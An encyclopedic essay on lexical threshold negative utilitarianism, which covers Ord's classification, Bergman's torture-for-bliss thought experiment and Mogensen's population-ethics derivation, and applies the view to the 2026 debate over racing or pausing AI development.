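# Lexical suffering thresholds and the choice between racing and pausing AI

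## The threshold view and the choice between racing and pausing AI

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by their effects on the happiness and suffering of everyone concerned. The best-known of these theories, classical utilitarianism, puts happiness and suffering on one scale and adds them up, so enough happiness can offset any suffering. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight. Some of them hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain intensity or depth. Philosophers call this position lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, or the threshold view for short, and they call suffering beyond the threshold extreme suffering, or torment.

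AI systems that match or exceed people at nearly all mental work may be only years away. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to build them as fast as possible, usually to get ahead of a rival (racing), or to stop or slow down for a time (pausing). Either course could lead to a future with far more happiness than there is now, to one with far more suffering, or to the end of humanity. A classical utilitarian weighs all of these outcomes against each other. Someone who holds the threshold view thinks that nothing can make up for torment, so they have to ask first whether racing, pausing or neither would lead to the least of it, and only then consider everything else.

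### Four forms of negative utilitarianism

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* sorts negative utilitarian views into four forms according to how far they give suffering priority over happiness. Ord wrote it to talk friends out of negative utilitarianism, but the classification does not depend on his conclusion.

- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs even the smallest suffering.
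- Lexical threshold: happiness counts, and it can outweigh some suffering, but there is also suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.
- Weak: happiness can outweigh any suffering, but at a poor rate of exchange, say ten units of happiness for one of suffering.

An example of Ord's distinguishes the absolute and lexical forms from the other two. He imagines a world of love and excitement without any suffering, and a threat that will reduce everyone in it to lives whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes (an image he borrows from Derek Parfit). Neither world contains suffering, so the absolute form ranks them equally. If one inhabitant of the happy world were about to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, and the only way to prevent it were to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes, the lexical form would require doing so, even though the smell of the rose already makes up for the prick.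 Replacing the prick with a year of torture for one inhabitant separates the remaining two forms.

| Form | Bliss without suffering | Bliss and one thorn prick | Bliss and one year of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | indifferent | muzak and potatoes | muzak and potatoes |
| Lexical | bliss | muzak and potatoes | muzak and potatoes |
| Lexical threshold | bliss | bliss | muzak and potatoes |
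| Weak | bliss | bliss | bliss, if there is enough of it |

On the threshold view, then, enough happiness can outweigh thorns, hunger and bad days, but no amount can outweigh torture. Ord also describes people who sound like negative utilitarians but are classical utilitarians who believe, as an empirical matter, that relieving suffering usually does more good than adding happiness. Such a person and a supporter of the threshold view may agree on every line of a hospital budget, but they can disagree about AI, where the happiness at stake might be enormous.

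This family of views goes back to Karl Popper's remark in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that, from the moral point of view, pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and least of all can one person's pleasure outweigh another's pain. Popper had public policy in mind, and according to Ord he later said that he had never meant the remark as a criterion of right action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* credits him with the name "negative utilitarianism", but Ord credits R. N. Smart, who published a short reply to Popper in 1958. The encyclopedia also reports Popper's warning that one generation's misery must not serve as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones, which clearly bears on any plan to run grave risks now for the sake of a splendid future.

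Knutsson (2016) objects that Ord's essay makes strong claims with too few caveats and does not direct readers to the publications that dispute them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* faults his treatment of Popper. These objections concern Ord's case against negative utilitarianism, but his four definitions are still a convenient way to classify its versions.

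### Torment first, everything else second

For the threshold view, two numbers describe any outcome. The first, T, is the amount of extreme suffering. The second, W, is everything else: all happiness, minus all the suffering that falls short of the threshold, such as headaches, boredom and ordinary grief. Written as a pair, an outcome is (T, W), and the rule for comparing two outcomes is short:

(T₁, W₁) is better than (T₂, W₂) if T₁ < T₂, or if T₁ = T₂ and W₁ > W₂.

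Less torment always takes priority, and W only breaks ties. This is lexical priority, which works like dictionary order, where "azure" comes before "baa" because of its first letter, regardless of the letters that follow.

A convenient unit for T is the person-year of torment, one person in extreme suffering for one year. Two people in torment for six months each also make one person-year. Let W run in happy years, and take three possible futures:

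- A = (3, 1,000)
- B = (2, 10)
- C = (2, 50)

The threshold view ranks C first, B second and A last. B and C contain the same amount of torment, and C ranks above B because it has 40 more happy years. A has twenty times as much of everything else as C, but it also has one more person-year of torment, so it would still rank last if its 1,000 were raised to a billion.

A classical utilitarian's ranking depends on how bad torment is on the common scale. If a person-year of torment is as bad as 100 happy years are good, A comes to 1,000 − 300 = 700, C to 50 − 200 = −150 and B to −190, so A ranks first. If the figure is 1,000 happy years, A comes to −2,000, B to −1,990 and C to −1,950, which matches the threshold view's ranking. But doubling A's happy years to 2,000 raises its total to −1,000 and puts it back on top. At any finite exchange rate, enough happiness outweighs a given amount of torment.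 So the threshold view differs from a very steep exchange rate only where W can become very large. Forecasts about advanced AI often involve such quantities, and two people who agree about every everyday choice may therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

Using the pair requires some decisions about what goes into T. Ord's definition refers to an *amount* of suffering, so many mild pains together might cross the threshold. Defenders usually set the threshold by how intense a pain is or how badly a life is ruined, so that thorn pricks never add up to torment, however many people have them. Another decision is whose threshold to use. In *Why I’m (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, a self-published review of Ord's essay, Contestabile (2016) points out that people differ in what they can recover from. Some Holocaust survivors fell into deep depression, while others found a new purpose in recording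 what had happened to them. He concludes that a single threshold valid inside every life is hard to defend, and prefers to ask when the happiness of some people stops making up for the misery of others. The pair works with either reading, as long as T counts the same thing on both sides of a comparison. But it leaves out differences among torments, so a year just past the threshold counts the same as a year of the worst pain imaginable.

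The word "person" is also imprecise. Contestabile's *Negative Utilitarianism and Justice* (2005) observes that negative utilitarianism covers all sentient beings, including those who could never sign a social contract. If AI systems or simulated minds can suffer, their torment belongs in T just as anyone else's does.

### Expected amounts, worst cases and s-risks

Racing and pausing AI could each lead to many different futures, some far likelier than others. Comparing the two therefore requires a rule for taking probabilities into account.

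The usual rule uses the expected amount of torment, which is the sum of the possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. An act with a 1-in-100 chance of causing 500 person-years of torment, and otherwise none, has an expected amount of 5 person-years.

Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, whatever the probabilities, and favors the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one act would cause 500 person-years of suffering at worst and 5 in expectation, and the alternative would cause 6 for certain. Maximin favors the certain 6 because 500 is worse than 6, while a comparison of expected amounts favors the first act because 5 is less than 6.

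Maximin is best known from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what their place in it would be. Contestabile illustrates the rule with two people who can have incomes of either 5 and 6 or 4 and 9. Under maximin, they should get 5 and 6 because the worse-off person gets more, even though the total is smaller. For someone who could turn out to be either person, the choice is a gamble, and following maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is better.

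The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin irrational. Contestabile's review of Ord retells a case like Harsanyi's. A woman in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job there or take an excellent one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. With the value of a fatal crash set at −890, expected value favors Chicago as long as the chance of a crash is below 1 percent. Maximin keeps her in New York at any probability above zero, and by the same reasoning she should never board a plane for a better life. The threshold view, like Harsanyi, weights outcomes by their probabilities, but it compares expected torment first and considers W only if the options are equal in expected torment. Exact ties between real options are rare, so in practice W would hardly ever affect the choice.

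An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. If a future civilization ran ten trillion digital minds and one in a hundred of them lived in torment, T would grow by 100 billion person-years every year, more than ten times as fast as if every living human were in torment.

Extinction is a separate kind of catastrophe, since a painless one would add nothing to T.

### Racing and pausing in late 2026

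The White House favors racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Donald Trump has announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States will stay ahead of China. His administration wants to remove regulatory barriers it considers unnecessary, and in September 2026 he maintained that a smart president is all the country needs to rein in AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had already recommended a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people.

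The argument for racing is that the first state to reach that point might soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and a lasting advantage over everyone else. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose the race, that the race itself could start a war by automating nuclear decisions and making each side afraid of falling behind, and that both sides could lose control of what they build. They also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. But according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview in the magazine Nautilus this autumn, both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

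*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would do this mainly by limiting the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The limit is tight, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inspectors would monitor any cluster larger than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. A ban on certain research would stop developers from getting around the limit with better algorithms. People could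 keep using existing AI.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about human extinction through AI, concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing. They also think a smaller pause would not be enough. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed making cheating harder by having manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones. In an interview with Nautilus, two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described a pause of perhaps ten years.

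The companies that build the most capable models have taken much smaller steps toward slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Also on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each further step. They also asked for common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind hasty ones.

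Amodei also wants a federal law. His principles for it include a risk assessment before each new training run, compulsory audits that would let a regulator ban a dangerous model, and independent assessors with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The six-week pause counts as a pause in the modest sense that it slows the most capable systems for a time. It is very short compared with a treaty that could last decades, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

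Scher and colleagues mention several plans that involve neither racing nor pausing, among them government licensing of AI development, a single international project in place of competing national ones, and early access to new capabilities for those who defend against attacks. Each would let development continue without making speed the goal.

Few of these arguments are about torment. Advocates of racing care who will hold power. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on the chance that AI will kill everyone, which they report many experts put at around 10 percent. They rank AI-driven surveillance and police-state oppression among the lesser dangers because humanity could probably survive them. A supporter of the threshold view has reason to doubt that ranking, since survival under a government that tortures its subjects for centuries would add to T every year, while a painless extinction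 would not. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they judge that the present course opens more. They treat this as a drawback to weigh against preventing extinction. On the threshold view, how the treaty's paths to authoritarian rule compare with those of the present course could decide the whole question.

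## Seventy years of torture in exchange for endless happiness

Supporters of the threshold view compare torment first because they believe that no amount of happiness could make up for it. In 2025 Aaron Bergman, who accepts most of utilitarianism, defended this belief with a thought experiment in which a single being must accept or refuse a bargain. He also made a weaker claim that even a classical utilitarian could grant, which is that someone can add up everyone's welfare and aim for the highest total without believing that happiness can offset every kind of suffering.

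### The bargain

The being in Bergman's thought experiment cares only about its own pleasure and suffering, each in exact proportion to how good or bad it feels. It never makes logical mistakes, can process unlimited information and knows what any experience would feel like. It will live the life of everyone in whichever world it chooses.

Someone offers the being 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of happiness. Our brains cannot picture such torture, so Bergman builds it from parts: boiling alive, suffocating slowly as the oxygen runs out, and the horror of a mother watching her son fall into a canyon after she reluctantly let him play near the edge. The being would feel all of these at once, and more, without the moments of relief or meaning that people sometimes find while suffering. Afterwards it would have love, awe and bliss until the heat death of the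 universe.

Bergman would refuse, and he thinks he would still refuse if he were perfectly rational. He also imagines having accepted and being asked, long after the torture, whether it was worth it. He expects he would call it "a terrible mistake".

The being chooses selfishly, but its choice bears on morality because it lives every life. A total utilitarian judges a world by the sum of the welfare in it, and the being experiences that whole sum. So on total utilitarianism, whatever is best for the being is best for the world. Bergman concludes that if the being would refuse the bargain, a utilitarian should not create 70 years of torture in exchange for happiness, however much happiness it would bring. He distinguishes such package deals from tragic choices, in which someone allows or even causes some suffering because every alternative contains more.

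Giving all the lives to one being also removes a common objection to utilitarian sacrifices. According to *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, the philosopher Robert Nozick protested that a person used for others' benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Bergman's being gets all of the good, so it could refuse only because of how the torture compares with the happiness, not because the bargain is unfair. But readers who share Nozick's worry may not accept a moral conclusion drawn from the being's choice. They could oppose the torture even if they thought the being would accept it, because in the real world the victims and the beneficiaries are different people.

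Bergman calls the thought experiment an intuition pump, not a proof. Nobody can ask the being what it would choose. By definition, its preferences match how good and bad experiences really are, so it would accept if enough bliss really could outweigh the torture. A reader who guesses its answer is therefore giving their own judgment about torture and bliss. They do so from the point of view of the one who has to undergo both, which makes it harder to treat the torture as one entry in a long sum. Bergman would be largely satisfied if a reader followed his reasoning and still said they would accept a lifetime of boiling alive for enough happiness. At least one utilitarian has replied that he would take the deal without hesitation.

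### The sixth premise

Many utilitarians assume that their theory already commits them to accepting such trades. Bergman lists the five premises that he takes to make up total utilitarianism:

- Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends on its consequences.
- Welfarism: only the pleasure and suffering of sentient beings matter in themselves.
- Impartiality: everyone's welfare counts the same.
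- Summation: the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of the individuals in it.
- Maximization: the best world is the one with the most welfare in total.

None of these premises settles what kind of quantity welfare is. The conclusion that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering needs a sixth premise, that welfare behaves like the real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a number line. Every real number has an opposite that cancels it out, as 2 cancels out −2. The real numbers also have the Archimedean property, which means that adding any positive number to itself enough times, however small it is, gives a total larger than any other number. If a day at the beach is worth 15 and a torture is worth −2 billion, then 133,333,334 days at the beach outweigh the torture.

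Bergman accepts part of the sixth premise. He tentatively thinks that duration and numbers of people behave like real numbers, so that suffering for twice as long is twice as bad, and a massage for fifty people is 25 percent better than one for forty. But he sees no reason to assume that torture must be some particular number of times worse than a pinprick. The philosopher Clark Wolf objects to a different part of the premise. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, Wolf holds that happiness has positive value and suffering has negative value, but denies that they can cancel each other out.

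One could reply that "summation" means adding real numbers, so the sixth premise is already part of the fourth. Bergman would then have shown only that some people who call themselves utilitarians are not really utilitarians. But that would not make it any more likely that happiness can offset torture. Anyone who builds real numbers into the definition of utilitarianism still has to give a reason to think that experiences fit the definition.

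### Ordered pairs and hyperreal numbers

To prove that the five premises do not imply the sixth, it is enough to find one consistent way of measuring welfare in which the five hold and happiness cannot offset torment. Bergman's example is a pair of numbers ranked in the same way as (T, W). Suppose that a world has three inhabitants. One has 40 happy years, or (0, 40). Another has a somewhat unhappy life without torment, (0, −5). The third has 30 happy years and one year of torment, (1, 30). Adding the pairs gives:

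(0 + 0 + 1, 40 − 5 + 30) = (1, 65)

The measure is impartial because it makes no difference who has which life, and a higher position in the ranking is always better. But (1, 65) ranks below (0, 0), an empty world. Adding a billion people with 80 happy years each raises the total to (1, 80,000,000,065), which still ranks below the empty world.

The other structure uses hyperreal numbers. These include all the real numbers, but also unlimited numbers, which are larger than every real number, and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The usual rules of arithmetic apply to all of them. Let H be a positive unlimited number, and let a person-year of torment be worth −H. The three-person world is then worth:

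40 − 5 + (30 − H) = 65 − H

H is larger than 65, so the total is below zero. H is also larger than 80,000,000,065, so the total stays below zero even with the extra billion people. Happiness still matters, because 66 − H is greater than 65 − H. Two years of torment are exactly twice as bad as one.

The hyperreal and ordered-pair models differ if happiness can be unlimited. In the hyperreal model, H² is larger than H, so a world with H² happy years and one year of torment would be worth H² − H, which is positive. With hyperreal numbers, the threshold view therefore also needs to assume that happiness is always finite. The bliss in Bergman's bargain is finite if it stops at the heat death of the universe. Truly endless bliss might justify the torture in the hyperreal model, but not in the ordered-pair model.

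Neither model is evidence that torment is worth −H or belongs in a separate column. As Bergman says, when people use mathematics to describe the world, their axioms are claims about the world and may be wrong.

### Continuity and sure losses

Defenders of offsetting sometimes appeal to a theorem about preferences between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It has four axioms. Completeness means that any two options are comparable. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options does not change which is better. If these three axioms and the fourth, continuity, all hold, then each outcome can be assigned a real number, called its utility, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility.

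As Bergman states it, continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is a probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C. *Measure of Morality* (2025), a mathematical treatment of egalitarian ethics, includes the axiom in the same form.

Let A be 1,000 happy years, B 10 happy years and C the 70 years of torture. As pairs, they are (0, 1,000), (0, 10) and (70, 0). For a classical utilitarian who thinks a year of torment is as bad as 100 happy years are good, C is worth −7,000. The gamble is as good as B when

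1,000p − 7,000(1 − p) = 10,

which gives p = 0.876. This person would accept a chance of torture of up to about 12 percent. On the threshold view, the gamble contains an expected 70(1 − p) person-years of torment, which is more than zero for every p below 1, and B contains none. So B is better at every probability. Even if the chance of torture is one in a billion, which amounts to about two seconds of expected torment, the threshold view favors the 10 happy years.

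Another common version of the axiom requires only that some gamble between A and C be better than B and some other gamble be worse. The example breaks that version too, because no gamble is better than B. But the outcomes (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 0) satisfy this looser version while breaking the first. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes gives (1, 0) in expectation, which is worse than (1, 5). If the chance of the best outcome is even slightly more than half, the gamble has less expected torment than (1, 5) and is better. No gamble is equally good. The threshold view breaks the looser version only when exactly two of the three outcomes contain the same amount of torment, as A and B did.

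People whose preferences break an axiom of rational choice can sometimes be victims of a money pump. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each trade, and end up with the original fruit and less money. Bergman correctly claims that nobody can do this to a person who drops only the continuity axiom. Expected pairs (T, W) form a single ranking without cycles, and a person who follows it only makes trades that move them up or keep them level. What they started with, minus a fee, ranks below what they started with, so no series of voluntary trades can lead there.

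In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, but he offers only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity. Suppose someone who holds the threshold view has a gamble that will almost certainly give them 1,000 happy years, with a one-in-a-billion chance of the torture. They would trade it for 999 happy years for certain, and they would still give up the full year if the chance were one in a trillion. Gustafsson points out that an exploiter could take a fixed amount from them for something that almost certainly makes no difference, and he thinks this is nearly as irrational as accepting a sure loss. But he admits that the principle behind this argument may be less compelling than the principle against accepting sure losses.

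The argument is weak against someone who thinks torture is infinitely worse than losing a happy year, since they would value the lower risk of torture more than the year they give up. Gustafsson concedes that an infinite difference might justify such choices. But he notes that anyone with such preferences should accept any finite loss, not just a small one, for the tiniest reduction in risk. The holder of the gamble should give up 990 of the 1,000 years as readily as one. Bergman accepts this for any probability above zero.

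In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if the other three axioms hold without continuity, utilities can take the form of lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* also covers this version. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) addresses how to combine many individuals' rankings into one for society.

Even with continuity, the theorem does not imply that happiness can offset torture. Suppose that w happy years have a utility of w/(w + 1), which approaches 1 as w grows but never reaches it, and that the torture has a utility of −2. Someone who maximizes the expected value of these real-valued utilities satisfies all four axioms, but if we add the utilities of the torture and the happiness, the total is always negative. A utilitarian rules this out by insisting that the billionth happy year adds as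 much as the first, which is a claim about summation, not about gambles. So Bergman concedes too much when he says that real-valued utility by itself implies that happiness can offset anything.

### The compensation schedule

Critics of the threshold view find it arbitrary that happiness can make up for a pain just below the threshold, but no amount of happiness can make up for one just above it. Bergman answers that the happiness required rises ever more steeply as pain approaches the threshold, so it never jumps suddenly from a modest amount to an infinite one.

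He starts with quantities that someone could in principle measure, so that he doesn't have to assume a common unit for happiness and suffering. Suffering might be measured by the temperature of an ice bath or the activity of neurons that signal pain, and happiness by activity in the brain's reward system. The only requirement is that a higher reading means more suffering or more happiness. The compensation schedule is a curve that shows, for each reading of suffering, how much happiness would make the being in the thought experiment indifferent between having both and having neither.

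Bergman gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose the threshold is at 5 and making up for a pain of strength s requires s/(5 − s) units of happiness. A pain of 4 requires 4 units, a pain of 4.9 requires 49, and a pain of 4.999 requires 4,999. At 5 the formula divides by zero, and no amount of happiness is enough. If the universe could hold only 499 units, nothing could in practice make up for a pain between 4.99 and 5, although the amount required would still be finite. Bergman mentions this practical limit. He also draws several possible curves, one of which stays almost flat until 4.5 and another of which begins to climb at about 2. The choice of curve greatly affects how much a pain of 4 matters, and he leaves that choice to science and moral philosophy.

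Bergman originally argued that if the happiness required to outweigh a pain grows without limit, a threshold is inevitable, but he agreed this was a mistake after a reader corrected him. If a pain of strength s requires s² units of happiness, the amount required has no upper limit, but some finite amount is still enough for every pain. A classical utilitarian can therefore accept that the worst pains require enormous amounts of happiness without accepting a threshold. A requirement that grows this way makes a threshold look less arbitrary if there is one, but it is not a reason to believe in one. It also does not settle whether two pains that feel almost the same can differ so much in importance, an objection that led Bergman to doubt part of his case.

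Bergman suggests that the step from an enormous finite number to infinity is small. He imagines a utilitarian who thinks an hour of cluster headache would require TREE(3) years of happy life, a number far too large to write out. He says this person has more in common with him than with a utilitarian who would accept a month. That may be so, but hardly any utilitarian would ask for TREE(3) years, and one who asks for fifty years is much closer to the one who would accept a month than to Bergman.

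### Reports from people in extreme pain

Bergman thinks philosophers underestimate extreme suffering because they mostly write about it in comfort. Words for pain rely on experiences that speaker and listener share, and most listeners have never had pain of this kind. Even people who have had it usually remember that it was terrible but can't recall how it felt. So he turns to people who are in such pain now or have it repeatedly.

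Cluster headache causes attacks of severe pain around one eye. A patient Bergman quotes likened it to somebody "pushing a finger or a pencil into your eyeball" without stopping. On some days he thought of jumping off the top floor of his building if it went on, but he knew the attacks would end and not return for three to five years. Bergman warns against concluding from the man's survival that the pain was worth bearing, because interviews leave out patients who killed themselves. People with akathisia, a state of unbearable restlessness that some psychiatric drugs cause, have described it as worse than hell. One could no longer rest, drive, cook, work or watch a film, and compared the pain to being endlessly "doused with gasoline and lit on fire".

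These reports are good evidence that ordinary estimates of the worst pain are far too low, but weaker evidence for a threshold. A person who would rather die than go on is comparing the pain with the life they can expect, perhaps a few decades of ordinary happiness, and a classical utilitarian can agree that such a life is not worth the pain. Nobody has experienced both the torture and the eons of bliss in Bergman's bargain. Someone in agony may also be no better at judging bliss than a comfortable philosopher is at judging agony.

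### Large numbers

Nobody can really grasp how much happiness the being would get. According to *Some thoughts on negative utilitarianism*, an older essay about the claim that no happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz, the amount needed to justify them may exist but be too large to imagine.

People who refuse the bargain tend to refuse just as firmly whether it offers ten billion years of bliss, 10¹⁰⁰ years or a number of years with ten billion digits. They would answer this way if no amount were enough, but also if all three numbers felt the same to them, which they probably do. Psychologists call this insensitivity to size scope insensitivity. The refusal alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

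Bergman replies that the being has unlimited powers of understanding. He argues that anyone who would refuse the bargain themselves, but thinks the being would accept, must believe that their own biases mislead them even in a simple choice about their own interests. He compares the refusal to the evidence economists get about people's preferences by watching what they choose. But the idealization removes biases only from the being, not from the people guessing what it would choose, and human brains do badly at comparisons like 70 years with 10¹⁰⁰ years.

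Varying the length of the torture is more revealing, because people can imagine short times. Many people who would refuse 70 years of torture might accept one second followed by a century of bliss. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, and Bergman thinks that suffering twice as long is twice as bad. So if a century of bliss can make up for one second, 2.2 billion centuries can make up for 70 years, and the full bargain is worth taking. To refuse it, he has to say either that no amount of bliss could make up for even one second of torture or that the badness of torture does not simply add up over time. When he began his essay, he was ready to say the first, even about the briefest torture. He now thinks the question is open, and suspects that a nanosecond on a hot pan does not feel like a nanosecond taken from the middle of an hour there.

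*Some thoughts on negative utilitarianism* also suggests that the dispute hardly matters, because a classical utilitarian who gives happiness a low enough value will agree with a negative utilitarian in all practical matters. That is true of choices within a human life, but not when the amount of happiness at stake can become very large.

### Evolution

Evolution may explain why extreme suffering seems so important. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in seconds by being eaten, but it can gain only a little from any one meal or mating. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains much stronger than the best pleasures. If the intuition comes from this, it may have nothing to do with moral truth.

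Bergman agrees that this has some force. But evolution also gave people a special concern for their relatives, and they came to see through reflection that strangers matter no less. He thinks reflection can also show which intuitions about suffering to trust. He adds that the argument barely affects the testimony of people in pain, since whether any happiness would be worth a cluster headache does not depend on how humans came to have such headaches.

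The evolutionary story may explain too little, because it predicts a strong aversion to severe pain but not an infinite one. An animal that would not risk a terrible injury for any amount of food would starve, and people accept small risks of agony whenever they drive to a restaurant. So evolution could explain why torture feels vastly worse than happiness feels good, but not the conviction that no amount of happiness could be enough. That conviction might come from careful reflection, as Bergman thinks, or from treating a very large number as if it were infinite.

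## One wretched life against any number of happy ones

Bergman's argument depends on what people think they would choose if offered unimaginable bliss. In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen instead derives a threshold from five principles for ranking populations, each of which sounds reasonable by itself. Together they imply that some lives are so wretched that adding even one makes the world worse, however many happy lives are added with it. Mogensen does not claim that this conclusion is true, but asks what people have to give up to reject it.

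### Five principles

Mogensen compares whole lives by their lifetime welfare, which is how well a life goes overall for the person who lives it. A zero level separates lives worth living from lives that are not. The argument uses two kinds of life below zero. A barely bad life is almost worth living, such as eighty dull years in which aches and boredom slightly outweigh the pleasures. A tortured life is long agony with almost nothing to relieve it.

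- Completeness: the axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to populations. A world of a thousand contented monks is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a world of ten thousand busy traders, even if nobody knows which.
- Transitivity: another axiom of that theorem. If the monks' world is at least as good as the traders', and the traders' is at least as good as a third, then so is the monks'.
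- Separability: people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better. If a village would be better with two happy children than with three unhappy ones, that remains true however many people lived in ancient Egypt.
- Torture priority: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad lives. The philosopher Tim Mulgan imagines ten billion people in constant agony all their lives. According to this principle, no number of slightly disappointing lives could be worse than that.
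- Always outweighable: adding good lives makes a world worse if enough bad lives come with them, even barely bad ones. For example, a million wonderful lives would not justify creating a trillion people whose lives are not worth living.

Mogensen abbreviates torture priority as CON-RRC because it is the contrary of what Mulgan calls the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. None of the five principles compares torture with happiness.

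### The derivation

Suppose that ten tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives. Mogensen first shows that a single tortured life must then also be worse than any number of them. Assume that it isn't. By completeness, one tortured life is then at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say 1,000. The rest follows from adding the same lives to both sides:

1. One tortured life is at least as good as 1,000 barely bad lives (the assumption).
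2. Two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and 1,000 barely bad lives (separability, adding a tortured life to both sides of line 1).
3. One tortured life and 1,000 barely bad lives are at least as good as 2,000 barely bad lives (separability, adding 1,000 barely bad lives to both sides of line 1).
4. Two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 barely bad lives (transitivity, from lines 2 and 3).

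Eight more rounds show that ten tortured lives are at least as good as 10,000 barely bad lives. But under torture priority, ten tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. So the assumption is false, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

Now take a world of 1,000 people, and consider adding a million wonderful lives and one tortured life.

1. Because good lives are always outweighable, some number of barely bad lives would more than cancel out the million wonderful ones. Say it is 50 million. The original 1,000 people by themselves are then better than the 1,000 with a million wonderful lives and 50 million barely bad lives.
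2. One tortured life is worse than 50 million barely bad lives. So by separability, the 1,000 with a million wonderful lives and 50 million barely bad lives are better than the 1,000 with a million wonderful lives and one tortured life.
3. By transitivity, the original 1,000 people by themselves are better than the 1,000 with a million wonderful lives and one tortured life.

The argument also works with a trillion wonderful lives instead of a million. It might take 50 trillion barely bad lives to cancel them out, but one tortured life is worse than 50 trillion barely bad lives too. The argument depends on the barely bad lives, although they don't appear in its conclusion. However many happy lives there are, enough barely bad lives would outweigh them, and one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

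A classical utilitarian rejects torture priority from the start. If a tortured life is worth −10,000 and a barely bad life −1, ten tortured lives come to −100,000, and 100,001 barely bad lives are worse. As Mogensen acknowledges, torture priority already gives tortured lives lexical priority over barely bad ones. The argument is therefore aimed at people who accept torture priority but think enough happiness could still make up for torture. It shows that they cannot keep both beliefs along with the other four principles.

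### Omelas

Mogensen doubts that the conclusion is plausible without the argument for it. Some philosophers support it with stories such as Ursula Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one starving child in a locked room. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave the city, and many readers sympathize with those who leave.

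Mogensen thinks readers sympathize because the citizens wrong the child by using it for their own benefit. Someone can believe this without believing that the city's happiness is worth less than the child's misery. Walking away doesn't make the world better, since the child still suffers. To separate the two beliefs, he imagines the child in a distant country, where its misery does nothing for Omelas but rescuing it would somehow destroy the city's happiness. He then no longer feels that the happiness is too small to justify leaving the child there. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, who discusses an earlier version of the story by William James, says his own intuition survives this kind of change.

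In *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Omelas is too mild a test. The child's life is horrible, but suffering can get far worse, and a supporter of the threshold could set it well below the child's level. The Center also points out that Mogensen's revised story involves destroying something that already exists, which people may oppose for other reasons. It would be fairer to ask whether to create the city and the child in an empty world. Both objections are sound, so Mogensen's intuition about Omelas is weak evidence against a threshold, but the objections are not evidence for one.

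He does not accept the conclusion, mainly because it seems to favor human extinction, since some future lives will almost certainly be wretched enough to count. The Center replies that the conclusion only compares wretched lives with happy ones and does not rule out that killing people is also terribly bad.

### What each way out costs

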